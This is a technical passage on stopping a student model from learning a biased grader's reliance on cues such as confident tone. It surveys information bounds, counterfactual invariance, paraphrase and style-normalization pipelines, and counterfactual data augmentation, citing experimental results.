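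The mutual information also has an upper limit, but this limit applies only if $a$ is the accuracy of the best possible guesser. *A New Approach of Deriving Bounds between Entropy and Error* (2013) credits the general form to Kovalevskij. For a balanced two-way cue, the limit is $2a - 1$ bits. At 75% accuracy, the remaining mutual information could therefore be anywhere from 0.19 to 0.50 bits.

The two rewriters from the previous section that left the tone guessable with 75% accuracy are at the two ends of this range. One blurs the tone of every answer, while the other leaves the tone of half the answers fully visible. The table adds another rewriter that leaves the tone fully visible in fewer answers. The last column assumes the same grader and the same clear content as before.

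| Rewriter | Best accuracy at guessing the tone | Bits left about the tone | Student's error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blurs every answer | 75% | 0.19 | 0% |
| Patchy, misses 50% of answers | 75% | 0.50 | 12.5% |
| Patchy, misses 19% of answers | 60% | 0.19 | 5% |

Counting the bits left after rewriting distinguishes the first two rewriters, which accuracy can't do. But the blurring rewriter and the one that misses 19% leave the same number of bits, and only the one that misses 19% causes the student to make errors, even though it looks better on accuracy.

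### How low the score should go

Even a perfect rewrite may leave the probe above chance. Suppose the model that wrote the answers used a confident tone in 70% of the right ones and 30% of the wrong ones. A probe that can detect from the content whether an answer is right can then predict its original tone with 70% accuracy. The content therefore carries 0.12 bits of information about the tone, which a rewrite can remove only by damaging the content.

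Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, recommends comparing every probe score with a floor, the score achievable from simple inputs, and a ceiling, the score achievable from the full input. In one experiment, a probe read an internal quantity from a network trained to pool the results of several studies. When the data changed, the probe's score fell from 0.64 to 0.40, but the ceiling also fell, from 0.82 to 0.47. The share of the available range that the probe recovered rose from 78% to 82%, so the lower score was not evidence that the network had become worse at representing the quantity.

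For a rewrite, the floor could be how much information the true label gives about the tone, and the ceiling how much the original text gives. If the floor is 0.12 bits, the ceiling is 1 bit and a probe finds 0.30 bits in the rewritten text, about a fifth of the removable signal is left. This share is a minimum, because a better probe might find more.

### Changing the cue and nothing else

A different approach is to ask what would happen to the student's prediction if only the tone changed. Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations*, write $X(z)$ for the text that would have existed if the cue had taken the value $z$ and everything else had stayed the same. A predictor $f$ is *counterfactually invariant* to the cue if

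$$f(X(z)) = f(X(z'))$$

for all values $z$ and $z'$, ignoring cases with zero probability. A student with this property gives the confident and the hedged version of the bread answer the same mark.

Ordinary data contains only one version of each text, so Veitch and colleagues worked out what invariance implies for observable data. Every invariant predictor must pass a test of statistical independence, and the test depends on how the data arose.

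| How the data arose | Example | The prediction must be independent of the cue |
|---|---|---|
| The label shapes the text | A critic's rating shapes a film review, and the cue is the genre | among texts with the same label |
| The text shapes the label, and a common cause links cue and label | Readers vote on whether a review is helpful, and the cue is its sentiment. Books attract cheerful reviews and generous votes | overall |
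| The text shapes the label, and selection links cue and label | The same votes, but the dataset keeps only reviews that are cheerful or helpful | among texts with the same label |

For films, it would be wrong to require that predictions be independent of genre overall. If fans of romantic comedies rate generously, an accurate predictor will give those films higher ratings on average even if it ignores genre. When sentiment and helpfulness votes share a common cause, comparing reviews with the same label is misleading. Among reviews that readers voted helpful, the cheerful ones are more often about books, whose readers vote generously, so their content is weaker on average. A predictor that looks only at content would then seem to depend on sentiment. The selection case also requires that the cue have no real influence on the label through the text.

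Training a model to pass the wrong test can make it more sensitive to the cue. Veitch and colleagues trained a language model to predict from Amazon reviews whether a product was clothing, a task in which the label shapes the text. When they penalized overall dependence on sentiment, the model became more sensitive to swapped adjectives than with no penalty. In another experiment, they planted an artificial cue in the words "the" and "a". Penalizing dependence within each label reduced the share of predictions that flipped with the cue to 1.4%, while penalizing overall dependence reduced it to 2.8% at best and lowered accuracy.

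Our grader doesn't fit neatly into any row of the table. Its marks depend directly on tone, so tone is a real cause of the label that the student trains on, even though it is irrelevant to whether the answer is true. Tone is also linked to content before grading, because a model that knows the answer tends to write both a correct claim and a confident sentence. Veitch and colleagues acknowledge that their method discards more information than necessary when the cue and the rest of the text share a cause. Comparing answers with the same true label reduces this problem but may not eliminate it, since a model can be more confident on some topics than on others.

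### Passing the test without being invariant

Independence is necessary for invariance but not sufficient, because predictions can be independent of a cue even when changing the cue would flip every one of them. For example, a student might pass half of the answers when they are written in a confident tone and half when they are written in a hedged tone. The pass rates would be the same whether it passed the same half in both tones, so that tone had no effect, or passed one half only when confident and the other half only when hedged, so that changing the tone flipped every prediction.

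This example is adapted from *Results on Counterfactual Invariance*, in which Fawkes and Evans (2023) prove that no set of independence conditions bounds how often predictions stay the same. In the example, if the student fails a share $p$ of answers in each tone, the share of predictions that tone doesn't affect can be anything from $|1-2p|$ to 1. A student that fails only 10% of answers must therefore make the same prediction in both tones for at least 80% of them, but that follows from its high pass rate and not from independence alone.

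Fawkes and Evans also show that exact invariance is a very strict standard. When all the variables are discrete, the only invariant predictors in almost every causal model are those that ignore everything the cue influences. If tone affects the choice of every word, the only invariant student is one that gives every answer the same mark. A low rate of flips is a more realistic goal.

A developer can measure that rate directly by making a confident and a hedged version of each answer and counting how often the student's prediction changes. The same pairs can test a rewriter before any student is trained. If a deterministic rewriter turns both versions of the bread answer into the same plain sentences, no student trained on its output can treat them differently. Both tests are reliable only insofar as the edits change the tone and nothing else.

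### When no single word gives the cue away

Whether a feature predicts a label is a separate question from whether changing the feature would change the label. *Informativeness and Invariance* (Eisenstein, 2022) shows this with a small grammar that generates restaurant reviews such as "the pizza was delicious".

If pizza gets positive reviews more often than sushi, the word "pizza" predicts a positive label, even though replacing it with "sushi" would not change any review's sentiment. A probe would flag "pizza" as a cue, but an invariance test would not.

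In the other version, these four phrases are equally common:

| | delicious | disappointing |
|---|---|---|
| **was** | positive | negative |
| **wasn't** | negative | positive |

Half of the reviews containing "wasn't" are positive, and so are half of those containing "delicious". Neither word alone is informative about the sentiment, but the two together determine it, and changing either one reverses it.

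The same pattern could hide a confident tone. Suppose rewritten answers contain "is certain", "isn't doubtful", "is doubtful" and "isn't certain" equally often. Logistic regression on word counts, a standard simple probe, would give every answer a 50% chance of being confident and find zero bits, even though a model that reads the words in combination would find the full bit. A developer who checked only individual words would wrongly conclude that the cue was gone.

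Eisenstein also shows that words lose all their individual predictive power only if the grammar's probabilities balance perfectly, which becomes less likely as the grammar grows. So almost every word in real text will slightly predict almost any label. Eisenstein concludes that separating harmful correlations from harmless ones requires knowledge of the task, not just statistics.

### Predicting the supervisor's errors

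In the case of imperfect labels, knowledge of the task suggests a more specific measurement. Since only predictable errors harm the student, the quantity to measure is the usable information that the rewritten text carries about the supervisor's error $E$ once the true label $Y$ is known:

$$I_{\mathcal{V}}(T' \to E \mid Y) = H_{\mathcal{V}}(E \mid Y) - H_{\mathcal{V}}(E \mid Y, T').$$

With unrestricted models, this is zero exactly when the errors are random with respect to the student's input within each true class, which the co-training condition ensures.

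The method of Hewitt and colleagues can estimate how much the text helps predict the marks beyond what the true label does. They train one probe on a baseline (here, the true label) and another on the baseline and the text, then compare the losses. Both probes need the true label because a probe given only the text might predict the marks less well than one given only the true label. The text would then seem to add nothing, even if it revealed many of the errors in the marks.

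This is narrower than asking whether the text predicts the cue. If the rewritten answers still reveal whether the original used British spelling, a probe for spelling will score highly, but that does no harm if the grader's mistakes are unrelated to spelling. In the example with the three rewriters, text that keeps the tone fully visible carries one bit of information about the tone but only 0.11 bits about the grader's errors. The blurring rewriter reduces the information about the errors to 0.025 bits.

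The measurement also covers cues that nobody thought to list and errors that come from the content, such as the grader's mistake about bread, so a high value doesn't show that the tone survived. Comparing the values before and after rewriting shows how much of the predictable error the rewrite removed.

The main difficulty in telling whether a cue has been removed is that it requires true labels. Zhang, Behzad and colleagues (2024), in *Data Checklist*, measured usable information in a dataset of paired Reddit replies, where the label records which reply got more votes. A small language model could extract 0.117 bits about the label from the text, and 0.066 bits from the difference in length alone. There is no independent correct answer to check the votes against, so these figures can't show how much of the effect of length is bias and how much reflects longer replies being more useful.

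Experts can check a sample of the answers to factual questions, but the sample has to be fairly large. Even if a probe's probabilities were perfect, testing it on 1,000 checked answers would measure the blurring rewriter's 0.025 bits with a standard error of about 0.008. Training the probe would take more checked answers. Zhang and colleagues treat anything below 0.01 bits as indistinguishable from zero.

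The average amount of information left after rewriting can still be misleading. The rewriter that misses 19% of answers leaves only 0.020 bits about the grader's errors, less than the blurring rewriter, but only the first causes mistakes. A developer should therefore also use the probe's predictions for individual answers to count how many marks are more likely wrong than right.

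## How do paraphrasing and style normalization work?

A language model can reword an answer in a single call. It takes more work to decide what the rewording should remove and to check that it removed only that.

### The rewriting pipeline

The developer starts by listing the cues that might predict the supervisor's mistakes. These cues depend on the supervisor. Most of the AI graders in *Judging the Judges* favored markdown, but they differed on padding. Given a short answer and a padded version of it, Llama 3.3 chose the longer one 44 percentage points more often than the shorter one, while Claude Sonnet 4 chose it 12 points less often. A developer should therefore test its own grader on such pairs instead of using a list made for another grader.

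Next come the rewriter and its prompt. For the grader who trusts confident, well-formatted answers, the prompt might be:

> Rewrite this answer in short declarative sentences, with no headings, lists or emphasis. Remove words that only express the writer's confidence. Keep every claim, name and number, including any that are wrong, and add nothing.

The instruction to keep errors matters because a capable model may correct them without being asked. If it corrects an answer that the grader marked wrong, the dataset will contain a right answer labeled as wrong. When Yin and colleagues had a model reformat faulty math solutions, they also told it to keep the steps and not fix mistakes.

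Khan, He and colleagues (2026), in *I Am No One*, tested how the prompt affects a rewriter's ability to hide who wrote a text. A small Llama model reworded posts by ten bloggers, and a classifier trained on original posts predicted the author of each. The classifier's F1 score, an accuracy measure that runs from 0 to 100, was 66 on the originals. It fell to 37 when the prompt asked only for a paraphrase, to 24 when it asked for a neutral style, and to 26 when it described the blogger's habits of tone, vocabulary, length and punctuation. So asking for a neutral style helped a lot, but describing the habits gave no further benefit on these posts. I expect it would help more to describe a grader's weaknesses, since a rewriter can't infer from an answer alone that the grader is lenient toward numbered points.

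The rewriter should receive only the answer. If it also received the pass or fail marks, it could word passed answers differently from failed ones. It should also rewrite every answer, including those that already look plain. If it rewrote only the confident ones, its phrasing would identify them.

A second model then checks that each rewrite kept the original's meaning. Khan and colleagues warn that the usual check, which compares vector representations of the two texts, can give a high score even when the rewrite has dropped names or technical terms. A safer check is to have the second model list the claims in each version and compare the lists. Using a different model from the rewriter reduces the risk that both overlook the same omission. *Can We Still Trace L1 Signals?* (2026), which tests whether rewriting hides an author's native language, follows a similar rule that no model classifies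 a text it rewrote. Answers that fail the check should go back to the rewriter. Deleting them could skew the dataset, because rewrites may fail more often on one kind of answer, such as heavily hedged ones.

The developer then has to train a probe on rewritten text. When Khan and colleagues rewrote a set of Google reviews, the classifier's F1 score fell from 77 to 21, but it rose to 35 when the classifier was retrained on rewritten reviews. The relevant figure is 35 because a student also trains on rewritten text.

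If the probe can still predict too many of the grader's mistakes, the developer looks at the answers where its predictions are most confident, adds the features that made those mistakes predictable to the list of cues, and runs the pipeline again. The final measurement needs new answers, because a prompt tuned on one set may work only on that set.

### From stripping markup to filling in a form

The table lists the main transformations roughly in order of how much they discard, though a heavy paraphrase can discard more than a careful translation.

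| Transformation | Cues it can remove | Cues it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Stripping format by rule | Bold type, list numbering, curly quotation marks | Tone, vocabulary, length |
| Replacing listed words | "Certainly", "perhaps", regional spelling | Confidence expressed in any other way |
| Rewording sentence by sentence | Favorite words, grammar habits | The number and order of sentences |
| Free paraphrase | Sentence order, paragraph structure | Tone, if the rewriter treats it as meaning |
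| Translation into another language and back | Idioms, spelling, exact word choice | The order of points, often the tone |
| Summary | Length, padding, repetition | The choice of main points |
| Extraction into fixed fields | Nearly all wording and layout | The claims, and which fields are empty |

None of these can remove a cue that is part of the content, such as the topic.

Rules and word lists take little compute, are predictable and treat every answer the same way, but they change only what someone thought to list. A paraphraser changes more, but the developer has less control over what it changes. *Unsupervised Style Representation Learning for AI-Text Detection via Paraphrase Inversion* (Rivera Soto, Chen and Andrews, 2026) defines style as whatever a paraphrase changes. By that definition, the confident tone that survived in the paraphrased bread answer isn't style, so a developer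 worried about tone has to ask for its removal.

Even a plain request to rewrite text pushes it toward one register. Van Nuenen (2026), in *Voice Under Revision*, gave 300 personal stories to GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. All three models moved the stories in the same direction on all 13 measures of style. For example, contractions and first-person pronouns became rarer, and words became longer. Asking the models to preserve the author's voice shrank the changes by about a third but didn't reverse them. On average, one model changed the stories more than twice as much as another, so a developer who switches rewriters halfway through a dataset will end up with two styles.

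Translation changes a text's exact wording. *Occluded Oculus* (2026) describes disguising authorship by translating a text through several languages in turn, with the disguise coming from the meaning lost along the way. In *Translation Artifacts in Cross-lingual Transfer Learning*, Artetxe, Labaka and Agirre (2020) trained models to decide whether one sentence follows from another, a task in which models often rely on how many words the two sentences share. They translated the training sentences into Finnish and back, one at a time, which tends to reduce this overlap. Accuracy rose from 65% to 81% on test items designed to exploit the shortcut, but fell from 73% to 57% on items that depend on recognizing opposites. Although the training labels didn't come from a biased supervisor, the experiment shows that rewriting inputs while keeping their labels can make a model rely less on a cue, but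 also weaken its understanding somewhat.

Summaries discard far more. Li, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing Authorship Attribution Risk in Student Texts Through Style-Conditioned Rewriting*, reduced students' forum posts to bullet points and had a model rebuild each post from them. They then trained classifiers on the rebuilt posts and tested them on original ones. Scores fell by about 2 points for predicting a post's subject and by 10 for predicting how confused the student was, compared with training on originals. When the model also received a template of the post, with its connecting phrases intact and its academic content blanked out, the losses shrank to 0 and 3 points. Much of the evidence of confusion was therefore in how students structured their posts. Summarizing would help remove confusion as a cue but would hurt a classifier meant to predict it.

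Fixed fields can preserve a cue in a new form, even though they look like the most thorough option. *SGHA* (2026) describes a system that proposes research problems. Before AI judges compare its proposals with those of other systems, a program puts all the proposals into the same fields, hides each system's name, and leaves a field empty if the system produced nothing for it. SGHA's proposals often include formal problem statements and assumptions, while the others tend to have motivations and evaluation plans. This procedure is fair to the systems, but a student could learn to recognize the source from the pattern of empty fields. Dropping every field that some sources leave empty would fix that, but it would also remove what the other sources put there.

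### One style or many

A developer can rewrite every answer in one style or give each answer a randomly chosen style. *Deep Learning From Four Vectors* (2022) compares the same two approaches for images: centering every picture and training on randomly shifted copies. Centering prevents position from affecting the prediction, whereas a model trained on shifted copies has to learn that position is irrelevant. However, a small change in a picture can sometimes produce a large change in its centered version.

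Text has no exact equivalent of centering, because a language model may turn the confident and hedged versions of an answer into slightly different "plain" sentences. Rewriting answers in random styles can partly hide these differences. If the choice of style doesn't depend on the original text, the style can predict the marks only by chance. But if 1,000 answers are split evenly between two random styles, their pass rates could easily differ by 3 percentage points by chance, and a student could learn from that difference.

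The fake-news detector SheepDog is trained on news articles and on rewrites of them in many styles. In *Fake News in Sheep's Clothing*, Wu, Guo and Hooi (2023) had GPT-3.5 rewrite each training article twice, once in a tone typical of reliable outlets (such as "neutral") and once in a tone typical of unreliable ones (such as "sensational"). The detector learns the correct label from the original article, and a second loss term penalizes it for making a different prediction on the rewrites. A third term trains it to identify what is wrong with a fake article, such as a lack of credible sources.

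Wu and colleagues then rewrote the fake news in the test set in the style of CNN and the real news in the style of a tabloid. On a dataset of political news and hoaxes, an ordinary detector had an F1 score of 52 on these articles, and SheepDog had 86. When trained without rewrites, SheepDog scored 53. On two other datasets, the gains were 3 to 5 points. *Exposing Cross-Modal Consistency for Fake News Detection in Short-Form Videos* (2026) also reports that a detector does worse without neutral, formal and sensational rewrites of the captions.

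SheepDog's labels were correct, so it could safely learn from the original articles. With a biased grader, the originals would still show the student which answers were confident, and the reward for matching the grader's mistakes would work against the consistency penalty. In that case it is better to train only on the rewrites.

### Style Pooling and the meaning of "neutral"

Normalizing text to one style requires choosing that style. Mireshghallah and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2021), in *Style Pooling*, treated this choice as a fairness problem. The style of a job application can reveal the applicant's age or race, but rewriting every application in the most common style would erase the way smaller groups write. They proposed two kinds of neutral style, an *intersection* that keeps what the groups' styles have in common and a *union* that mixes features of all the groups so that the text no longer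 points to one of them.

Their model treats each real sentence $x$ as a restyled version of a hidden neutral sentence $y$. Since nobody has examples of the neutral sentences, the model learns a rewriter $q(y \mid x)$ by maximizing

$$\mathbb{E}_{q}\big[\log p(x \mid y, \text{group})\big] - \text{KL}\big(q(y \mid x)\,\|\,p(y)\big).$$

The first term is high when a second network can rebuild the original sentence from the neutral one. This network also receives the author's group as input, so the neutral sentence needs to carry the content but not the group's style. The second term pulls the neutral sentences toward $p(y)$, a distribution that defines what counts as neutral.

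To build $p(y)$, Mireshghallah and Berg-Kirkpatrick train a separate language model $p_j$ on each of $M$ groups and combine them in one of two ways:

$$p_{\text{inter}}(y) = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{j} p_j(y) \qquad p_{\text{union}}(y) \propto \prod_t \min_j\, p_j(y_t \mid y_{<t}).$$

The average favors the style most groups share. If two of three groups spell a word one way, sentences with that spelling get about twice the probability. The union formula's effect is less obvious, because a minimum penalizes any word that is rare in even one group, but Mireshghallah and Berg-Kirkpatrick showed by experiment that it mixes styles. They split restaurant reviews into three groups and misspelled five different common words in each. The intersection model corrected 99% of the misspellings. The union model corrected 45% and introduced misspellings in 46% of the places where the other groups had used the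 normal spelling. A classifier given either model's rewrites identified the group at close to chance.

The intersection model can also penalize words that give a group away. Each word gets a score based on its frequency $f_j$ in each group,

$$s = \frac{\max_j f_j - \min_j f_j}{\max_j f_j},$$

so a word that teenagers use four times as often as adults scores 0.75. The rewriter becomes less likely to use a word as its score rises, and a multiplier sets the strength of the penalty.

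The main test used blog posts by teenagers and adults. One classifier predicted the author's age group. Another predicted whether the author was a student or worked in the arts. It was trained on original posts in which 80% of the students were teenagers and 80% of the arts workers were adults. The fairness gap is the difference between the share of teenage students and the share of adult students that this second classifier identified as students.

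| | Original | Intersection | Intersection, penalty 25 | Intersection, penalty 40 | Union |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age classifier's accuracy | 64.7% | 64.2% | 60.9% | 59.8% | 64.0% |
| Age guesses made with over 75% confidence | 14.2% | 14.0% | 4.8% | 2.5% | 14.2% |
| Occupation classifier's accuracy | 65.6% | 65.3% | 65.1% | 59.6% | 65.4% |
| Fairness gap | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.36 |
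| Perplexity (lower means more fluent) | 41.7 | 41.6 | 42.8 | 58.2 | 42.1 |

The moderate penalty halved the fairness gap with almost no loss of accuracy or fluency. The strong penalty made the text less fluent without narrowing the gap further. When the imbalance was 95% instead of 80%, the intersection model narrowed the gap from 0.54 to 0.23 even without a penalty. The union model barely improved fairness in either case.

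The age classifier's accuracy barely fell, perhaps because teenagers and adults write about different things. But its confident guesses, which cause the most harm when a student learns from a biased grader, became much rarer. The classifier was a small, pre-transformer network, and a stronger one might have stayed confident more often.

Perplexity measures how predictable the text is to GPT-2, so it doesn't detect lost content. In one rewrite, the intersection model shortened "these were common phrases" to "these were common". Human raters still preferred its output to that of A4NT, an earlier system that disguises one group's style as another's. They judged the intersection model's sentences closer in meaning to the originals in 72% of comparisons and more fluent in 60%.

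The fairness results apply only partly to imperfect labels. The occupation classifier had already learned the link between age and occupation from the original posts, and only the test posts were rewritten. The experiment shows that rewriting can keep a model from acting on a cue it has learned, but it didn't test whether rewriting the training data keeps the model from learning the cue.

Developers can now ask a language model to rewrite text in a neutral style, but what counts as "neutral" then depends on the model. Van Nuenen's results suggest that the style will tend to be polished and impersonal.

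### Letting a second model find what gives the cue away

A fixed prompt works only if the developer knows which features to mention. Staab, Vero and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models are Advanced Anonymizers*, have a second model find them. Their aim is to hide personal attributes such as age or location, and the algorithm is short:

1. A guessing model reads the current text $t_i$, tries to infer each attribute, and explains what its guesses are based on.
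2. If it can't infer any of them, or the loop has reached a fixed number of rounds, the algorithm stops.
3. Otherwise, a rewriter receives the text and the guesses, and edits the passages that gave the attributes away. This produces $t_{i+1}$, and the loop starts again.

Both models receive only the current version of the text, so the guesses reflect what a new reader could infer from it. Staab and colleagues found that further rounds hid more information.

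For the grader's answers, the attribute would be the original tone. Given the paraphrased bread answer, the guessing model might guess "confident" and cite "without a doubt" and "it is well established". The rewriter would remove both phrases, and in the next round the guessing model might find no cues. The loop needs two changes. It should stop when the guessing model's confidence falls below a threshold, because even a random guess between two tones is right half the time. The guessing model should also cite only wording, because if it infers a confident tone from the truth of the claim, the rewriter will start editing the claim.

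Unfounded guesses cause a similar problem. Duan, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Look Twice before You Leap*, found that when small models run the loop, they keep rewriting in response to imagined or trivial clues until a detailed story becomes a vague summary. Their version adds a third model, which rates how valid each guess is before any editing. The rewriter acts only on guesses that pass, and the loop ends when none do. Duan and colleagues reason that small models are better at checking an inference than at producing one.

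### Should the student read rewritten text after training?

The argument that removing a cue makes the student rank answers by their chance of being right applies only to inputs like those it trained on. Suppose the student trained only on short, plain sentences, and after deployment it receives an answer that opens with "Absolutely!" in bold. The graded examples included no such answers, so the student can't have learned from them that the grader was lenient toward that style, but it also never learned to ignore it. Its reaction depends on its pretraining, which included plenty of text whose confident authors were right.

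Models trained on rewritten text often lose little average accuracy when tested on raw text. Artetxe and colleagues' model scored 92.1% on original English sentences after training on originals, and 91.4–91.9% after training on text translated into another language and back. In Li and colleagues' study, classifiers trained on direct paraphrases and tested on original posts lost about a point at most. The loss can be much larger when the rewrite discards more, as with the 10-point loss for posts rebuilt from bullet points, though some of that loss came from missing information.

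Performance can suffer more in the reverse case, when a model trained on original text is given rewritten inputs. Artetxe and colleagues tested models on English sentences and on sentences machine-translated into English from 14 other languages. Training on original text gave 77.7%, while training on text translated into Finnish and back gave 82.3%. *On the Impact of Anonymization on the Performance of Large Language Models* (2026) reports that existing models did worse on benchmarks with anonymized inputs. The average drop was 6.9 points for Qwen2.5-72B and 2.3 for the much weaker Teuken-7B. Part of the drop may come from losing useful information in the names. A developer who plans to train on raw text and rewrite inputs only at deployment should therefore test the combination first.

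None of these experiments used labels from a biased grader, and a student with good average accuracy on raw text may still be swayed by tone on hard questions. The safer default is to rewrite deployment inputs too, with the same rewriter and prompt as in training. This requires an extra model call per input, and the student never sees whatever the rewriter leaves out. These drawbacks are usually acceptable for a student that scores other models' answers. Rewriting also helps if another model trains on those scores, because that model can't raise its score through a tone that the rewriter removes.

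Some students have to read raw text, for example because an extra call would be too slow. For them, training on many styles is better than training on one, because raw text will be less unfamiliar. SheepDog reads unmodified articles at test time, and its F1 scores on the three datasets were 88, 76 and 93, compared with 87, 74 and 82 for the ordinary detector. Before relying on such a student, the developer should run the test with confident and hedged pairs on raw answers.

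A developer who can't retrain the student can still rewrite its inputs. In *Improving Black-box Robustness with In-Context Rewriting*, O'Brien, Ng and colleagues (2024) had a language model produce several versions of each input and combined a frozen classifier's predictions on them. With BERT as the classifier, accuracy on unfamiliar kinds of text rose by an average of 4.5 points. Rewriting only the inputs on which the classifier was uncertain kept the gains and required 58% fewer rewrites. Such selective rewriting is risky with a biased grader's student, because the student may be most certain about the answers whose tone has misled it.

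## How does counterfactual augmentation break the link between cue and label?

Researchers use the name "counterfactual augmentation" for two methods. Both add edited copies of the training examples so that the cue no longer goes with one label more than another. One method adds *content edits*, copies in which the editor changes the content until the correct label flips and leaves the rest alone, including the cue. The other adds *cue edits*, copies in which the editor changes the cue and keeps the content and the label.

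| Version | Text | Is it true? |
|---|---|---|
| Original | Starch certainly hardens more slowly in the cold, so bread will definitely go stale later in the fridge. | No |
| Content edit | Starch certainly hardens faster in the cold, so bread will definitely go stale sooner in the fridge. | Yes |
| Cue edit | Starch perhaps hardens more slowly in the cold, so bread will possibly go stale later in the fridge. | No |

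After the content edit, a confident tone appears with one true answer and one false one. After the cue edit, the same false answer appears in both tones. Either way, tone stops predicting the label if the copies are labeled correctly. Nearly all the evidence comes from datasets where most of the copies are labeled correctly.

### Editing the content until the label flips

Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2019), in *Learning the Difference That Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*, had crowdworkers edit the content of 2,500 film reviews by hand, half of them positive and half negative. Each revision had to reverse the sentiment, stay coherent and make no unnecessary changes. A negative review of a horror film thus became a positive review of a horror film. The researchers read every revision and rejected about 2%.

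They then trained several classifiers, including BERT, a small pretrained language model, and a support vector machine (SVM) that uses only word frequencies. The table shows percent accuracy on original and revised test reviews.

| Training reviews | SVM, original | SVM, revised | BERT, original | BERT, revised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,700 original | 80.0 | 51.0 | 87.4 | 82.2 |
| 1,700 revised | 58.3 | 91.2 | 80.4 | 90.8 |
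| 1,700 of each | 83.7 | 87.3 | 88.5 | 95.1 |
| 3,400 original | 85.1 | 54.3 | 90.2 | 86.1 |

The SVM trained only on originals did no better than chance on the revisions. It had learned to associate "romantic" with praise and "horror" with criticism. The workers had no reason to change such words, so in the combined data each appeared about equally often in good and bad reviews and no longer predicted sentiment. Training on the combined data instead of the same number of original reviews lowered both classifiers' accuracy on original test reviews by less than two points. It also raised BERT's accuracy on other kinds of text, from 80.0% to 85.1% on Amazon reviews and from 79.3% to 82.9% on tweets.

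Kaushik and colleagues repeated the experiment on natural language inference, where a model reads a premise and a hypothesis and decides whether the premise implies the hypothesis, contradicts it or does neither. BERT trained on 8,300 original pairs scored 77.8% on original test pairs but only 44.6% on pairs with a revised premise. When most of the 8,300 training pairs were revisions, it scored 73.5% on the original test pairs and 64.6% on those with a revised premise.

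A classifier that reads only the hypothesis shouldn't be able to do this task at all. But when trained on 8,300 original pairs, it got 60% right, compared with 35% for always guessing the most common label, because the wording of a hypothesis often indicated its label. In the combined data, the same hypothesis appears with three different labels, depending on the premise, and the classifier's accuracy fell to 44%.

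### Why models use the cue in the first place

A model that can read the content might seem to have no use for the cue. Kaushik, Setlur and colleagues (2020), in *Explaining the Efficacy of Counterfactually Augmented Data*, use a linear model to show why it uses the cue anyway. A hidden factor $z$ influences both a content feature $x_1$ and a cue $x_2$, but only the content affects the label $y$. In a simple case,

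$$x_1 = z + u_1, \qquad x_2 = z + u_2, \qquad y = a x_1 + u_3,$$

where $z$ and the $u$ terms are independent with variance 1. If a regression measures $x_1$ exactly, it gives the content a weight of $a$ and the cue a weight of zero. If it measures $x_1$ with an error of variance $s$, the weights become

$$\text{content: } \frac{3a}{3+2s} \qquad\qquad \text{cue: } \frac{as}{3+2s}.$$

With $s = 1$, the content's weight is $0.6a$ and the cue's weight is $0.2a$. As the error grows, the content's weight falls to zero and the cue's weight rises to $0.5a$, because the cue carries information about $z$ and therefore about the poorly measured content.

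A model trained on limited data represents the content of a text imperfectly, and Kaushik, Setlur and colleagues argue that this has a similar effect to measurement error. Content edits fix the problem by changing $x_1$ without changing $z$ or $x_2$. The cue then carries no information about the content, so its best weight is zero however poorly the model represents the content. If the analogy holds for a student that grades answers, content edits should help most on questions that are hard for the student, where tone is most useful as a cue.

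The researchers tested one prediction of this theory by replacing parts of the training text with random words. An SVM trained on intact film reviews scored 87.8% on film reviews and 79.9% on Yelp reviews. Adding noise to the passages that people considered decisive for the label lowered these scores by about 11 and 29 points, respectively. Adding noise to all the other passages lowered the film score by about 10 points but raised the Yelp score by 1.5. This fits the theory, since a model trained without usable cues has to rely on the content, which carries over better to other kinds of text. The researchers call the link between their linear model and real text speculative.

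### When the edits miss part of the content

Content usually consists of many features, and an editor may change only a few of them. Joshi and He (2021), in *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data*, explain how this can teach a model to ignore the others. Suppose a premise says that two children are eating pizza, and the editor flips the label of the hypothesis "the two children are eating" by changing "eating" to "drinking". The word "two" now appears with both labels, just as a cue would. After enough such pairs, a model learns to check the verb and ignore the number, so it fails when somebody changes "two" to "three".

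Joshi and He show that in a linear model, training on such partial edits can be worse than training on no edits if the edited features carry too little of the content's signal. When content and cue are equally informative, the paper puts the threshold at about 77% of the signal, but redoing the algebra from its definitions gives 50%.

The researchers trained RoBERTa, a stronger relative of BERT, on one type of edit at a time. After training on 1,400 inference examples in which the editors had only inserted words, it scored 79% on tests of the same type, compared with 75% after training on ordinary data. But it did worse than with ordinary data on tests where the editors had replaced single words (68% compared with 75%) and on tests where they had added or removed negations (55% compared with 69%). On a question-answering dataset, however, training on word replacements gave better results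 than ordinary data on all five types of edit tested.

The benefit also shrank with more data and stronger models. On a different inference dataset, edited examples from crowdworkers helped only when the training set had fewer than about 2,000 examples. BERT's accuracy was about the same with the edits (60.2%) as without them (59.7%), while RoBERTa's fell from 73.8% to 70.0%. Joshi and He suggest that the stronger model could already learn most of what the edits covered from ordinary data. Both models are tiny by current standards, but the trend is discouraging for using content edits with a highly capable student.

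The edits even strengthened one cue, since hypotheses with words like "not" were contradictions more often in the edited data than in the ordinary data. RoBERTa's accuracy on hypotheses that contain a negation but aren't contradictions fell from 63% to 56%. A developer who creates wrong answers by editing right ones should therefore vary the edits. If every wrong answer has a changed number, the student may learn to check numbers and little else.

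### Changing the cue and keeping the label

Cue edits avoid this problem because they keep all of the content, but the developer must know what the cue is. *Data Augmentations for Improved (Large) Language Model Generalization* (Feder, Wald and colleagues, 2023) studies hospital notes, where the cue is the caregiver's writing style. Hospitals send patients with certain conditions to certain caregivers, so a model can learn to predict the condition from the style. Those predictions fail at a hospital with different staff.

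Their remedy is to estimate what each note would have looked like if each of the $K$ caregivers had written it, and to train on all the versions with the original label:

$$\frac{1}{NK}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{c=1}^{K} \ell\big(h(\hat{x}_i(c)),\, y_i\big).$$

Here $\hat{x}_i(c)$ is note $i$ as caregiver $c$ might have written it, $y_i$ is the patient's condition, $h$ is the model and $\ell$ is its loss on one note.

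A caregiver's notes reflect their patients as well as their style. A caregiver who mostly sees patients with high blood pressure will record blood pressure in every note. A rewriter that imitates those notes may add a reading for a patient whose blood pressure was never taken. To avoid this, Feder and colleagues use the patient's medications, laboratory results and vital signs to find similar patients of the other caregiver, and imitate only the notes about those patients.

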